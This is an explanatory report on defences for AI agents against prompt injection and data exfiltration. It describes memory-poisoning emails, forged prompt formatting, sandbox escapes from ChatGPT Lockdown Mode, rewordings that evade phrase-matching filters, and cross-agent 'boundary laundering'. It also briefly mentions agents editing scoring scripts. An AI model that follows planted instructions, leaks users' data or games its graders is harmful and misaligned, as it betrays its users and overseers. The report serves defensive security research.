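OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (28 January 2026) explains how Safe Url decides which links ChatGPT may open. A program with no access to users' conversations or accounts compiles an index of web addresses, and ChatGPT may automatically open any address already in it. For any other address, ChatGPT either looks for a different source or asks the user first. The post does not mention ZombieAgent, so this may not be exactly what OpenAI changed in December.

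The post also explains why OpenAI did not simply approve a list of trusted sites. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors to other addresses, so a request to an approved site can end at an attacker's. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings, which users might learn to dismiss without reading.

An address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's private data. This is a much better basis for a defence than the rule against altering links, because an attacker can no longer use any address they like. But the agent's choice between public addresses still conveys some information, so Embrace The Red argues that small leaks remain possible. The blog calls the change a significant improvement and suggests limiting these leaks by preventing the agent from opening the same address repeatedly in one session.

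A good defence also has to be present wherever the channel exists. OpenAI introduced an earlier check on links in December 2023, but according to Embrace The Red, some of its apps for Apple devices did not have it. OpenAI says the index is meant to prevent quiet leaks through the address itself, and does not guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

Data could also leave without a web link. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reported a hidden path to the internet from the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. The safeguards covered ordinary outgoing requests but not the background service that this path used. OpenAI closed the path on 20 February 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously.

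A week before that fix, OpenAI introduced a broader control. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that switches off Deep Research and several other features, and limits web browsing to stored copies of pages. This removes many of the ways a hijacked agent could send data out, but also some of the features that make an agent useful. OpenAI first offered the setting to organisations and extended it to personal accounts in June.

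ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode also had a gap. ChatGPT can write a web page and show a preview of it in a sandbox, which should prevent the page from contacting outside servers. Check Point found that a window opened from the preview could escape those limits. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported in November that this allowed data to leave a conversation even with Lockdown Mode on. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026. Testing how well the language model resists hostile instructions would not have found the flaw, because it was in the preview feature.

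OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* acknowledges that data may still escape through permitted apps or unforeseen combinations of features. The setting does not change memory or file uploads, and it does not keep hostile instructions out of what ChatGPT reads. A sentence hidden in an uploaded file can still make ChatGPT's answer wrong, even if no private data leaves the conversation.

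## Malicious instructions that enter through different channels

A company could try to stop malicious instructions from reaching the model instead of limiting their effects. Many filters built for this purpose check only the user's message.

Suppose an employee asks the coding agent to sort customer messages, and a filter finds nothing wrong with the request. The agent later opens the company's labelling guide, where somebody has planted an instruction. The filter doesn't check the guide because it runs before the agent opens it. It misses web pages and replies from the data-cleaning agent for the same reason.

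The filter also misses stored notes, even when they are older than the request, because the program hosting the agent adds them to the prompt separately. The session that produced a note may also have begun with a harmless request. If the data-cleaning agent reads a planted instruction and passes it on to another agent in its own words, a filter that looks for the original wording may not recognise it.

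A company could put a filter on every channel. But a sentence that a model ignores in one channel may persuade it in another.

### Why a model may trust its memory more than a tool result

Developers train models to give some parts of a prompt priority over others. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) lists the usual order, from highest to lowest priority, as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user, the model's own replies and tool results. A model trained this way should ignore an instruction in a web page if it conflicts with what the user asked for.

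Chang and colleagues forged the formatting that separates the parts of a model's input, so that an instruction planted in a tool result seemed to come from a higher-priority source. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection against agents, this raised the average attack success rate across six models from 5.2% to 32.1%. The instruction still arrived in a tool result, so the models were responding to its apparent source.

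A planted instruction can gain the same advantage through memory, without any forgery. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that reads a hostile email as a tool result and saves part of it to memory. In later sessions, the saved text enters the system prompt. Defences that inspect tool results no longer apply, and training the model to obey its system prompt may even help the attacker.

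Das and colleagues did not test this explanation by presenting the same sentence both ways. They did measure how well attacks through memory work.

### An email that takes effect a hundred sessions later

The test system was an email assistant that could read the inbox, send messages and remember things between sessions. The attack began with one email from a stranger. When the assistant read it, a hidden instruction entered its memory to send the user's message to the attacker, but only when the user discussed a sensitive subject such as tax or health. In the main test, the user had 100 unrelated sessions before raising the subject. An attack counted as successful only if the attacker received all the private details in the message.

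The attacks were adaptive, meaning the researchers redesigned them with the defence in mind. For each combination of subject, memory design and defence, an automated search rewrote the email for up to 40 rounds. The researchers then tried the best version on 20 new cases, three times each. With no defence, the success rates were as follows.

| How the assistant remembers | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
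|---|---|---|
| A list that the assistant updates | 85% | 15% |
| Facts that a second model extracts | 80% | 85% |
| Searchable excerpts from past conversations | 85% | 80% |
| Past conversations kept in the prompt until space runs out | 100% | 60% |

GPT-5-mini was far safer with a list than with extracted facts, possibly because it had to decide to save an entry to the list, while the second model extracted facts automatically. But Gemini was no safer when it had the same choice. Gemini did worst with the fourth design, which has no separate memory store, so extra trust in stored notes is probably not the only reason these attacks work.

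The individual rates are not very precise. When the researchers shuffled the order of the 100 harmless sessions, the rates had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points for the searchable excerpts and 33 for the conversations kept in the prompt.

### Four defences for memory

Das and colleagues also tested four defences. The table shows the range of Gemini's results across the memory designs each defence applied to. "Ordinary tasks" is the average success rate on seven kinds of harmless work.

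| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80–100% | 74–99% |
| Store only what the user wrote | 5–10% | 75–89% |
| Save nothing after reading the inbox | 0–5% | 54–71% |
| Limit each memory to 80 characters | 20–85% | 59–89% |
| Block sending after any contact with outside text | 0% | 51–71% |

Storing only the user's words keeps the stranger's email out of memory, but it also makes the assistant forget its own advice. With searchable excerpts, Gemini's success at recalling its earlier suggestions fell from 95% to 25%. If the assistant instead saves nothing after reading the inbox, it cannot later recall anything from that session.

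Neither of these defences should let the hostile instruction into memory, yet a few attacks on Gemini still succeeded. Gemini also leaked in 5% of runs when it had no memory and no defence. The hostile email may still have been in the inbox, where the assistant could read it again. If so, the memory defence worked, and the attack came back through a tool result. However, 5% is only three runs out of 60, and these could all come from a single test case.

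The length limit works only if an attack needs more than 80 characters. With Gemini's list, the attack success rate stayed at 85% because the search could find shorter attacks. For GPT-5-mini, the same limit cut the success rate with extracted facts from 85% to zero.

The last defence labels every memory that the assistant writes after reading outside text, whether or not the text looks like an attack. If the assistant reads the inbox or retrieves a labelled memory, it cannot send email for the rest of that session. A planted memory can take effect only if the assistant retrieves it, and retrieving it stops the assistant from sending email. Das and colleagues prove that this stops the attack, provided that every copy the assistant makes of the outside text is also labelled.

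The assistant can then no longer read an email and reply to it without the user's help, which is much of what people want from an email assistant. Like ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, this defence does not stop planted text from distorting the assistant's answers.

### One check at six handoffs

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *ChannelGuard*, tried to cover many channels with one kind of filter. In their system, a planner splits a question into subtasks, three workers answer them with the help of a tool and a shared memory, and a final model combines the answers. A check, which they call a gate, inspects text at six handoffs:

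- from the user to the planner
- from the planner to a worker
- from the tool to a worker
- from memory to a worker
- from a worker to memory and to a verifier, a separate model that judges whether the answer is safe
- from the combined answers to the final model

Each gate has the same list of 20 typical attack phrases. A small language model converts every sentence and every phrase into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The gate then compares them using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match:

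risk(text) = the highest value of cos(sentence, phrase) over all pairs

The gate blocks text with a risk of 0.60 or more. If the risk is at least 0.42 but below 0.60, the gate passes on only the first two sentences. The gate scores each sentence separately, so an attacker cannot hide a hostile sentence by surrounding it with harmless ones.

The researchers tested five models with the same 30 questions for each attack. An attack succeeded if a harmless marker word appeared in the final answer. Each gate took about five milliseconds, and the gates did not change accuracy on 30 mathematics problems.

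The clearest improvement was against direct injection, where the attack was in the user's message. The success rate fell from 80% to 3% on Qwen3-4B and from 77% to 10% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers removed only the input gate, which checks the user's message, the rates rose to 73% and 77%. Removing any other gate had no effect on either model. The input gate therefore provided nearly all the protection against this attack, even though the system had five other checks.

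On GPT-5, the rate fell from 33% to 17%, but with only 30 questions, that drop could easily be chance. In a second set of runs with all the gates on, the rate was 7%.

The high rates without gates may overstate the danger. A user's message is supposed to contain instructions, and a model that prints a harmless word because the message asks for it is arguably doing its job. The result matters more when a stranger can add text to that message, for example if the user pastes text from a website.

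The gate's middle option, which keeps only the first two sentences, was also safer for tool results than for user messages. It was safe for every tool result the researchers tested, because the attacks came at the end. In user messages the attack came first, so the gate often kept it and discarded the question. Only 41% of the shortened messages were safe on Llama and 51% on Qwen. An attack at the start of a tool result would presumably also survive.

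### What stopped each attack

Hossain and colleagues also used each run's log to record what had stopped the attack. They counted an attack as successful if the marker word appeared in the answer. Otherwise, they credited a gate if one had blocked any text, then the cloud provider's filter if it had acted, and the model in all remaining cases.

They did this for 90 attacks on each model. Thirty were in tool results, 30 were blunt instructions in memory, and 30 were memories that imitated messages from the system or another agent. GPT-5 ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud with Azure's content filter, and the other models had no such filter.

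| Agent model | No gates: filter | No gates: model | No gates: attack succeeded | Gates on: gate | Gates on: filter | Gates on: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54 | 36 | 0 | 32 | 22 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 36 | 0 | 54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 84 | 6 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

Without gates, no attacks succeeded against either GPT-5 or Llama, but for different reasons. Azure's filter stopped 54 of the 90 attacks on GPT-5. Hossain and colleagues call this "borrowed safety", because the company that builds the agent benefits from a protection it does not control. If the company moves GPT-5 to another provider or switches to another model, the attack success rate could rise even though the company's own code has not changed.

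Azure's filter was also uneven. It stopped all 30 of the blunt memory attacks, 24 of the 30 attacks in tool results, and 6 of the 30 direct injections, but none of the memories that imitated other sources.

The log cannot show whether GPT-5 would have resisted the 54 attacks that Azure's filter blocked. It might have resisted them all, as the Claude models did. Running GPT-5 without the filter would settle the question.

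Ten of the 30 direct injection attacks on GPT-5 succeeded, and the log records six others that Azure's filter stopped. If those six had also succeeded, the rate would have been 53%, still well below the 77–80% on Llama and Qwen. Hossain and colleagues emphasise the missing filter when they compare these models, but it cannot explain the whole gap. Qwen and Llama are also much smaller, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters.

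Some of Qwen's apparent safety in the table also came from the verifier, which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 59 of Qwen's 84 safe runs without gates, the verifier had flagged a worker's answer as unsafe and the run had ended in a refusal. A flag did not always mean that an attack was about to work, because the verifier also flagged six of Qwen's 30 runs with no attack.

The gate on tool results blocked all 150 attacks, 30 on each of the five models. But only two of those attacks, both on Qwen, had succeeded without the gates, so the success rate fell from 1.3% to zero. On Llama, the gates blocked 90 attacks that had all failed without them, so the risk did not change.

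Such a gate may still be worth having in case a future model obeys planted text more readily. It will make the same decision about the same text after the company changes models, but the text may differ because other models in the system can rewrite it first. One memory attack invented a record of the user's earlier consent. The memory gate blocked it in 20 of 30 runs on GPT-5, 11 on Qwen and none on Llama. All of these attacks failed, but the gates didn't stop any of the ones on Llama.

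### When the same attack uses different words

The input gate compares each sentence with its list of phrases, so Hossain and colleagues rewrote the direct attack to avoid those phrases. The new version made the same demand politely, as part of a supposed quality check.

| Agent model | Original wording, gates on | Reworded, no gates | Reworded, gates on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17% | 67% | 67% |
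| Qwen3-4B | 3% | 63% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 57% | 57% |

The reworded attack entered through the same channel, and the same gate blocked it in only two of 90 runs. Anyone who tested only the original wording on Qwen would have estimated the risk from that channel at 3%, but rewording the attack raised it to 60%.

This gate could easily detect the original attacks because they resembled phrases on its list. Some began with nearly the same words, and one blocked tool result had a similarity score of 0.95. Three of the 20 phrases also contained the marker word, but this mattered little, since the gates still blocked almost as many tool and memory attacks on Qwen and Llama when the researchers replaced the marker with random text. The rest of the attack still resembled the list, however, so the 150 blocked tool results are weak evidence that the gate would block attacks with new wording.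 The researchers tried the polite rewording only in the user's message, not in tool results or memory.

Lengthening the list from 20 phrases to 50 did not change the success rate of direct injection on Qwen or Llama.

Other defences worked better against the reworded attacks. A filter that used a Claude model to judge the user's message cut their success rate to zero on Qwen and Llama, but only to 43% on GPT-5. SmoothLLM, which runs a model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt, cut the rate to between 13% and 20%. In this experiment, both defences covered only the user's message, so an attack in a tool result would have bypassed them.

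The gates covered more channels than the Claude filter but recognised fewer wordings. A company could place a filter like the Claude one at every handoff, but it would have to pay for an extra model call each time. Hossain and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

Attackers can vary an attack within a channel by changing its formatting as well as its wording. When Chang and colleagues forged the formatting in tool results, the success rate against OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on AgentDojo rose from 0.3% to 51.4%. Tested with plain text alone, the model would have seemed almost immune to instructions in tool results.

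### Results for coding, browsing and computer use

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Some system cards report prompt injection results separately for each surface, meaning the setting in which the agent works, such as a web browser or a coding tool. A single surface can include several channels, since a coding agent, for example, may read both files and web pages.

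*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives these attack success rates. Computer use means operating a desktop by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The safeguards are protections that Anthropic adds around the model.

| Model | Computer use | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 80.4% | 7.4% |
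| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 55.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0% |

Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were both more than four times as vulnerable in the browser as in computer use. Without safeguards, Opus 4.6's average rate across the two surfaces is about 49%, which is not close to its rate on either one.

The gap can be even larger between browsing and coding. VentureBeat reports that browser attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards. Digital Applied (2026) reports a success rate of 2.1% for coding attacks on the same model and 0.4% for those on the newer Claude Fable 5. The coding and browser tests used different attacks, which may explain part of the difference.

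If these rates held in practice, an Opus 4.8 agent that met 95% of its attacks while coding and 5% while browsing would have an overall rate of 3.6%. With an equal split, the rate would be 16.8%, even though the model was no weaker on either surface. A company can calculate its own risk from the separate rates, but not from an average based on someone else's mix of tasks.

Separate results for the model and its safeguards, like the log of what stopped each attack, show whether protection comes from the model or the safeguards. Safeguards reduced the success rate of browser attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. A company that built its own browser agent on the same model might not have those safeguards, so the lower figure might not apply to its agent.

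OpenAI separates its results for GPT-5.6 by how the attack enters. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, an August 2026 update to the system card reported that direct attacks on the Sol version succeeded about 0.05% of the time. Attacks hidden in emails, web pages, files and other tool content succeeded 3.77% of the time, roughly 75 times as often. At these rates, if a test used 99 direct attacks for every hidden one, less than 0.1% of all the attacks would succeed.

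In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, direct attacks were more successful. The models and attacks differed from OpenAI's, and OpenAI counted a direct attack as successful only if the user overrode a higher-priority instruction. A company therefore cannot assume that the same channel is the weakest for every agent.

OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5.5 covered only attacks that OpenAI already knew about and that came through connectors. VentureBeat notes that the model scored 0.963 out of 1, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. That score doesn't measure how GPT-5.5 would do in a browser or a coding tool.

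Newer models are much better at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that this was where Claude Opus 5, as an agent, made its largest safety gains over Opus 4.8, across coding, computer use and browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a browser attack success rate of zero across 129 scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

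Even if the 129 browser scenarios were independent, Opus 5's result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. Changing the test can also affect some models much more than others. Without safeguards, Mythos Preview's browser rate rose from 0.7% in the earlier set of 148 scenarios to 5.9% in the later set of 129, while Sonnet 4.6's fell from 55.4% to 50.7%.

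## Failures that defences share, and defences that cover several vectors

Checking one vector at a time can make a system look safer than it is, because defences that seem separate may fail together. It can also make the system look harder to defend than it is, because one design change may close several vectors at once.

### When two layers fail for the same reason

A common-cause failure occurs when several defences fail together because they depend on the same thing. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish the root cause, such as a design error, from the coupling factor, such as identical software, which exposes several components to that cause. If two filters use the same language model, the model is the coupling factor. The root cause might be a style of writing that the model fails to recognise as an attack.

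The simplest way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a shared cause that disables every component at once, and that the other failures are independent. If two layers each fail with probability q, then

P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β)q)² + βq

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks, and a tenth of those misses have a shared cause. Both filters then miss the 1% of attacks affected by that cause. If their other misses are independent, about 1.8% of attacks get past both filters (0.01 + 0.09² = 0.0181). If all the misses were independent, 1% would.

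A third filter with the same weakness would lower the figure only to about 1.07%, compared with 0.1% for three independent filters. At least 1% of attacks would get through however many such filters the company added. With two filters, cutting the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth would lower the figure about as much as adding the third.

The beta-factor model is crude, because a shared cause may disable only some of the layers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a more detailed method in its risk models but still considers the beta factor useful when data are scarce. For industrial sensors, a standard checklist that Rausand and Lundteigen describe gives β values between 1% and 10%. Filters built on the same language model could easily share a larger fraction of their failures.

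The calculation also treats attacks as random. An attacker who finds a wording that gets past both filters can send it every time, so 1.8% is not a useful estimate of that attacker's chance of success.

Coupling factors can be hard to spot. The NRC describes a 1998 case at the Sequoyah nuclear plant, where electric motors drove some water pumps and a steam turbine drove others. Pumps of both types failed because of their packing, the material that seals the shaft. Similarly, two companies may sell filters that look different but rely on the same underlying model.

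Defences against different attack vectors can also share a dependency. A company might forbid its coding agent to train on test data, instruct it to keep customers' details private, and choose a model whose developers trained it to ignore planted instructions. These measures address leakage, privacy and prompt injection, but they all depend on the model following the right instructions, whereas a locked scoring script does not.

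### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers once hoped to avoid shared failures by having several people write the same program separately. The computer would run all the versions and take the majority's answer. This approach, called N-version programming, works best if the programmers make unrelated mistakes, an assumption Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

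Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and checked the results against a trusted reference program.

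Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, more than one program failed, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

The published counts also show how much a second program would have helped. On average, a single program failed on 702 tests in a million, and a pair chosen at random failed together on about 13. A system that needed only one of the two to be right would have failed 54 times less often than a single program. If the failures had been independent, the pair would have failed together on about 0.4 tests in a million, so the actual rate was about 36 times higher.

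In the beta-factor model, a shared cause behind less than 2% of each component's failures is enough to produce that result. When components rarely fail, unrelated failures almost never coincide, so even a rare shared cause accounts for nearly all joint failures.

The students had made similar mistakes on the difficult parts without copying each other, and many of the joint failures involved programs from both universities. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of the computer's limited precision. Other programs missed one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The version written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions.

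Knight and Leveson studied one fairly small problem, and they did not conclude that multiple versions are useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish that versions fail independently at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs. This question has become practical again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started to experiment with them. Versions written by one model may well share more mistakes than versions written by 27 people.

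### Choosing defences with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply the same ideas to systems that detect intruders. Let Q be the share of all attacks that a detector misses, and θ(x) its chance of missing one particular attack x. For two detectors A and B,

P(both miss) = Q_A · Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the attacks that are hard for A are mostly hard for B too. It is negative if the attacks that are hard for one detector are mostly easy for the other, and the pair then does better than two independent detectors would.

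The following invented filters for planted instructions show why this matters. Half of the attacks are blunt commands and half are polite requests.

| Filter | Blunt commands missed | Polite requests missed | All attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 30% | 16% |
| B | 4% | 32% | 18% |
| C | 40% | 4% | 22% |

A company that bought the two best filters would choose A and B. If misses are unrelated within each kind of attack, 4.8% of attacks get past that pair, although multiplying their average miss rates would suggest 2.9%. Only 1.0% get past A and C. C is the worst filter on its own, but it is the best one to pair with A because it catches the polite requests that A misses. Its advantage over B grows if attackers notice and send only polite requests, since 9.6% then get past A and B but only 1.2% get past A and C.

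Littlewood and Strigini call this tailored diversity, and contrast it with merely keeping defences apart. The internet's 13 root name servers, which direct traffic to the right part of the network, are spread around the world. One fire cannot destroy them all, but distance does not protect them from a software defect they all share. Similarly, Hossain and colleagues' six gates share a list of phrases, so wording that avoids those phrases might pass every gate.

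### Alignment techniques with the same failure modes

The problem also affects alignment techniques, methods for making an AI system behave as people intend. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven techniques by asking which of seven conditions could make each one fail.

Three of the cheapest techniques had almost the same weaknesses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the better ones. A variant replaces the human ratings with an AI system's. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. On Dung and Mai's analysis, all three could fail if:

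- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps
- a model learns early in training to feign good behaviour
- training on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave more widely
- judging an answer is about as hard as producing it
- good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations

Two other techniques, debate and representation engineering, have far fewer weaknesses in common. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty. Dung and Mai suggest combining the two, although their detailed analysis lists the last condition above as a weakness of both.

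Dung and Mai reason about how techniques might fail, and they call their analysis highly exploratory. Their table and text sometimes disagree. In the table, they rule out deception and collusion as weaknesses of iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard task into easier ones for AI systems, but in the text they write that the method may be prone to both. The table's yes-or-no entries also don't show how often two techniques would fail on the same occasion, so nobody could derive a value of β from them.

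### Least privilege and complete mediation

The opposite objection is that attacks often share a step, and one defence at that step can stop them all. Saltzer and Schroeder described two principles for building such a defence in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975).

Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the powers their job requires. The coding agent needs the text of customer messages, but not customers' telephone numbers, the test labels, or the ability to edit the scoring script or send email. Withholding what it doesn't need gives it fewer ways to cheat or leak data, and an attacker who hijacks it gains less. But the company still has to remove each power separately, and Atinafu and Cohen's experiment showed that removing one leaves the others. A single change can block several attacks when they all need the same access. For instance,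 moving the grader off the agent's machine stops several benchmark exploits that require the agent and grader to share a machine.

Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." The hidden route out of ChatGPT's code environment existed because the safeguards on ordinary outgoing requests did not cover it. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a system outside the model that checks every tool call. The check is the same whether a call results from an attack, a model's error or ordinary pursuit of the task, so it could stop an agent from oversharing by mistake, which a filter for planted instructions would not.

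The same design relies on one checkpoint and on whoever writes its rules. One wrong rule may open every vector that depends on it, so complete mediation can itself create a common-cause failure. The system blocks a call if the check crashes, but this does not protect against a badly written rule.

*L3M* (2026) gives a simple example of least privilege for an agent that handles bug reports. Strangers can write anything in a report, so the agent never reads one. Instead, a separate program sends the report to a fresh model with no project files or network access to check whether it describes a particular kind of fault. The program passes only "yes", "no" or "unclear" to the agent. A planted instruction can still hijack that model, but it can only cause a wrong answer.

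### CaMeL: a plan that untrusted text cannot change

Most tasks need more than a one-word answer. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets an agent work with untrusted text while keeping that text away from the model that decides what to do. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the job applications in a database and send the summary to Julie on Slack.

1. A planning model sees the request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the applications. It writes a short program that reads the database, requests a summary and sends it to Julie.
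2. Ordinary software, the interpreter, runs the program and stores the applications without showing them to the planning model.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the applications and writes the summary.
4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its origin and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the data and the labels, and allows or blocks the call.

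If an applicant hides an instruction to email all the applications to a stranger, only the second model reads it, and that model cannot send email. The program has no step for emailing strangers, and nothing in the database can add one.

The labels and policies are necessary because an attacker might not need to change the plan. If the user asks the agent to send a report to the address in the meeting notes, someone who can edit the notes can change the address. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that separating the models protects the choice of actions, while the policy protects the data those actions use.

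Planted text can still distort a summary when an agent uses CaMeL. It can also influence which branch of a plan the agent takes, for example by making an urgent complaint look routine. CaMeL does not address reward hacking either, since the planning model could write a program that edits the scoring script unless a policy forbids it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the restricted form of Python used for plans makes it difficult to guarantee how information flows.

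*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models, using a language model to rewrite attacks based on which earlier ones had worked. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced success on ordinary tasks the most.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The planning model has to write its program before it sees any results, so it must know their format in advance, whereas an ordinary agent can look at a result and then decide what to do.

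### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits what an agent can combine. In any one session, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside

The rule draws on the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta". Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a spam message containing instructions to forward the user's private mail. The attack needs all three properties, so a developer can stop it by removing any one. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or ask a person to approve each message to a new recipient.

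The rule does not depend on a filter recognising the attack, and it covers every channel that could bring in a hostile instruction. But it helps much less when there is no attacker. The rule allows an agent that reads only trusted documents to have both private data and a way to send it out, and AgentLeak's results suggest that such an agent might still overshare. It could also edit a scoring script or train on test data. Meta says that the rule does not cover agents' mistakes or false statements in their answers, and that it should supplement least privilege.

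| Vector | CaMeL | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text makes the agent send private data out | Closed within one agent if the policies cover it | Closed if the agent truly lacks one property |
| The agent overshares without an attack | Depends on the policies | Open for an agent with private data and outside contact |
| Planted text makes an answer wrong | Open | Open unless the agent reads no untrusted text |
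| The agent edits the scoring script or trains on test data | Open unless a policy forbids it | Open |

Meta lists the drawbacks as inconvenience for users and limits on what the agent can do, but does not measure them. The loss of usefulness can be substantial, judging by Das and colleagues' results for an assistant that could not send email after contact with outside text. Asking a person for approval would keep the agent more useful, but Meta warns that users may approve requests without reading them.

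### Flaws that are harmless alone

None of the Rule of Two's three properties is a flaw by itself. *ASTELD* (2026), which examines the OpenClaw assistant, describes the danger as a property of the architecture rather than a bug in the usual sense. A reviewer who approved each permission separately could approve all three without seeing a problem. Reviewing permissions in combination takes more work, because ten permissions form 120 possible sets of three.

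A group of agents can violate the Rule of Two even if each agent satisfies it. One agent might read web pages, another might have access to customer records and a third might send email. If they pass text to one another freely, the whole system has all three properties. Memory can cause the same problem across sessions that each satisfy the rule, unless the developer treats notes from untrusted sources as untrusted input when the agent reads them later.

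Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated such a chain with three agents, each running CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and an orchestrator gave them both instructions. The user asked the agents to send Julie a summary on Slack, but the researchers had planted an instruction in the database to also email the data to an outside address.

The database agent followed its original plan and returned the records. The orchestrator also followed its plan and put the summary into a request to the messaging agent. But the messaging agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user. Its planning model therefore read the planted text and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outside address.

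Every agent had kept the data it treated as untrusted away from its own planning model. The failure occurred because text that was untrusted in one agent became trusted in the next, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call "boundary laundering". They also prove, under mild assumptions about what users can ask, that if a system has at least two agents and any tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data influence an agent's plan.

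Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and data. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the instruction, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average. On a prompt injection benchmark, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL on each agent had crossed from one agent to another.

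The gap matters despite the low rate, because the benchmark's attacks were not written to exploit it. An attacker who knew about the handoff might succeed much more often. A chain like this is a separate vector in which every step must succeed, but a company that lists vectors agent by agent would leave it out.

### When to patch and when to redesign

A patch makes sense when the flaw is specific and the defender can describe exactly what to forbid. For example, making the scoring script read-only is easy and doesn't hinder an honest agent. A patch is less promising when attackers can easily vary the attack. In tests by Ma and colleagues on GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard stopped all of the fixed attacks, but 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeeded.

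Patches can also reduce an agent's success on ordinary tasks more than structural defences do. The filters PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced it by a quarter to a half on every model, because they removed harmless text that the agent needed. Two structural defences, Progent and ROPE, reduced it by at most seven percentage points. Progent limits which tools an agent may use for a given request, and ROPE checks whether sensitive details in a tool call came from the user.

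The wording of a user's request also affects how often attacks succeed. Some of Ma and colleagues' tasks left the choice of action to outside text, such as "do everything on the to-do list at this address". With no defence, 87.5% of the fixed attacks on these tasks succeeded on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 43.3% when the user had specified everything. Such attacks are hard to filter out because they can look like another item on the list. Progent and ROPE kept the success rate at or below 11%. On many of these tasks, Progent let the agent read but not change anything, which could also prevent it from doing what the user wanted. ROPE usually blocked details that an attacker had planted, because they did not come from the user.

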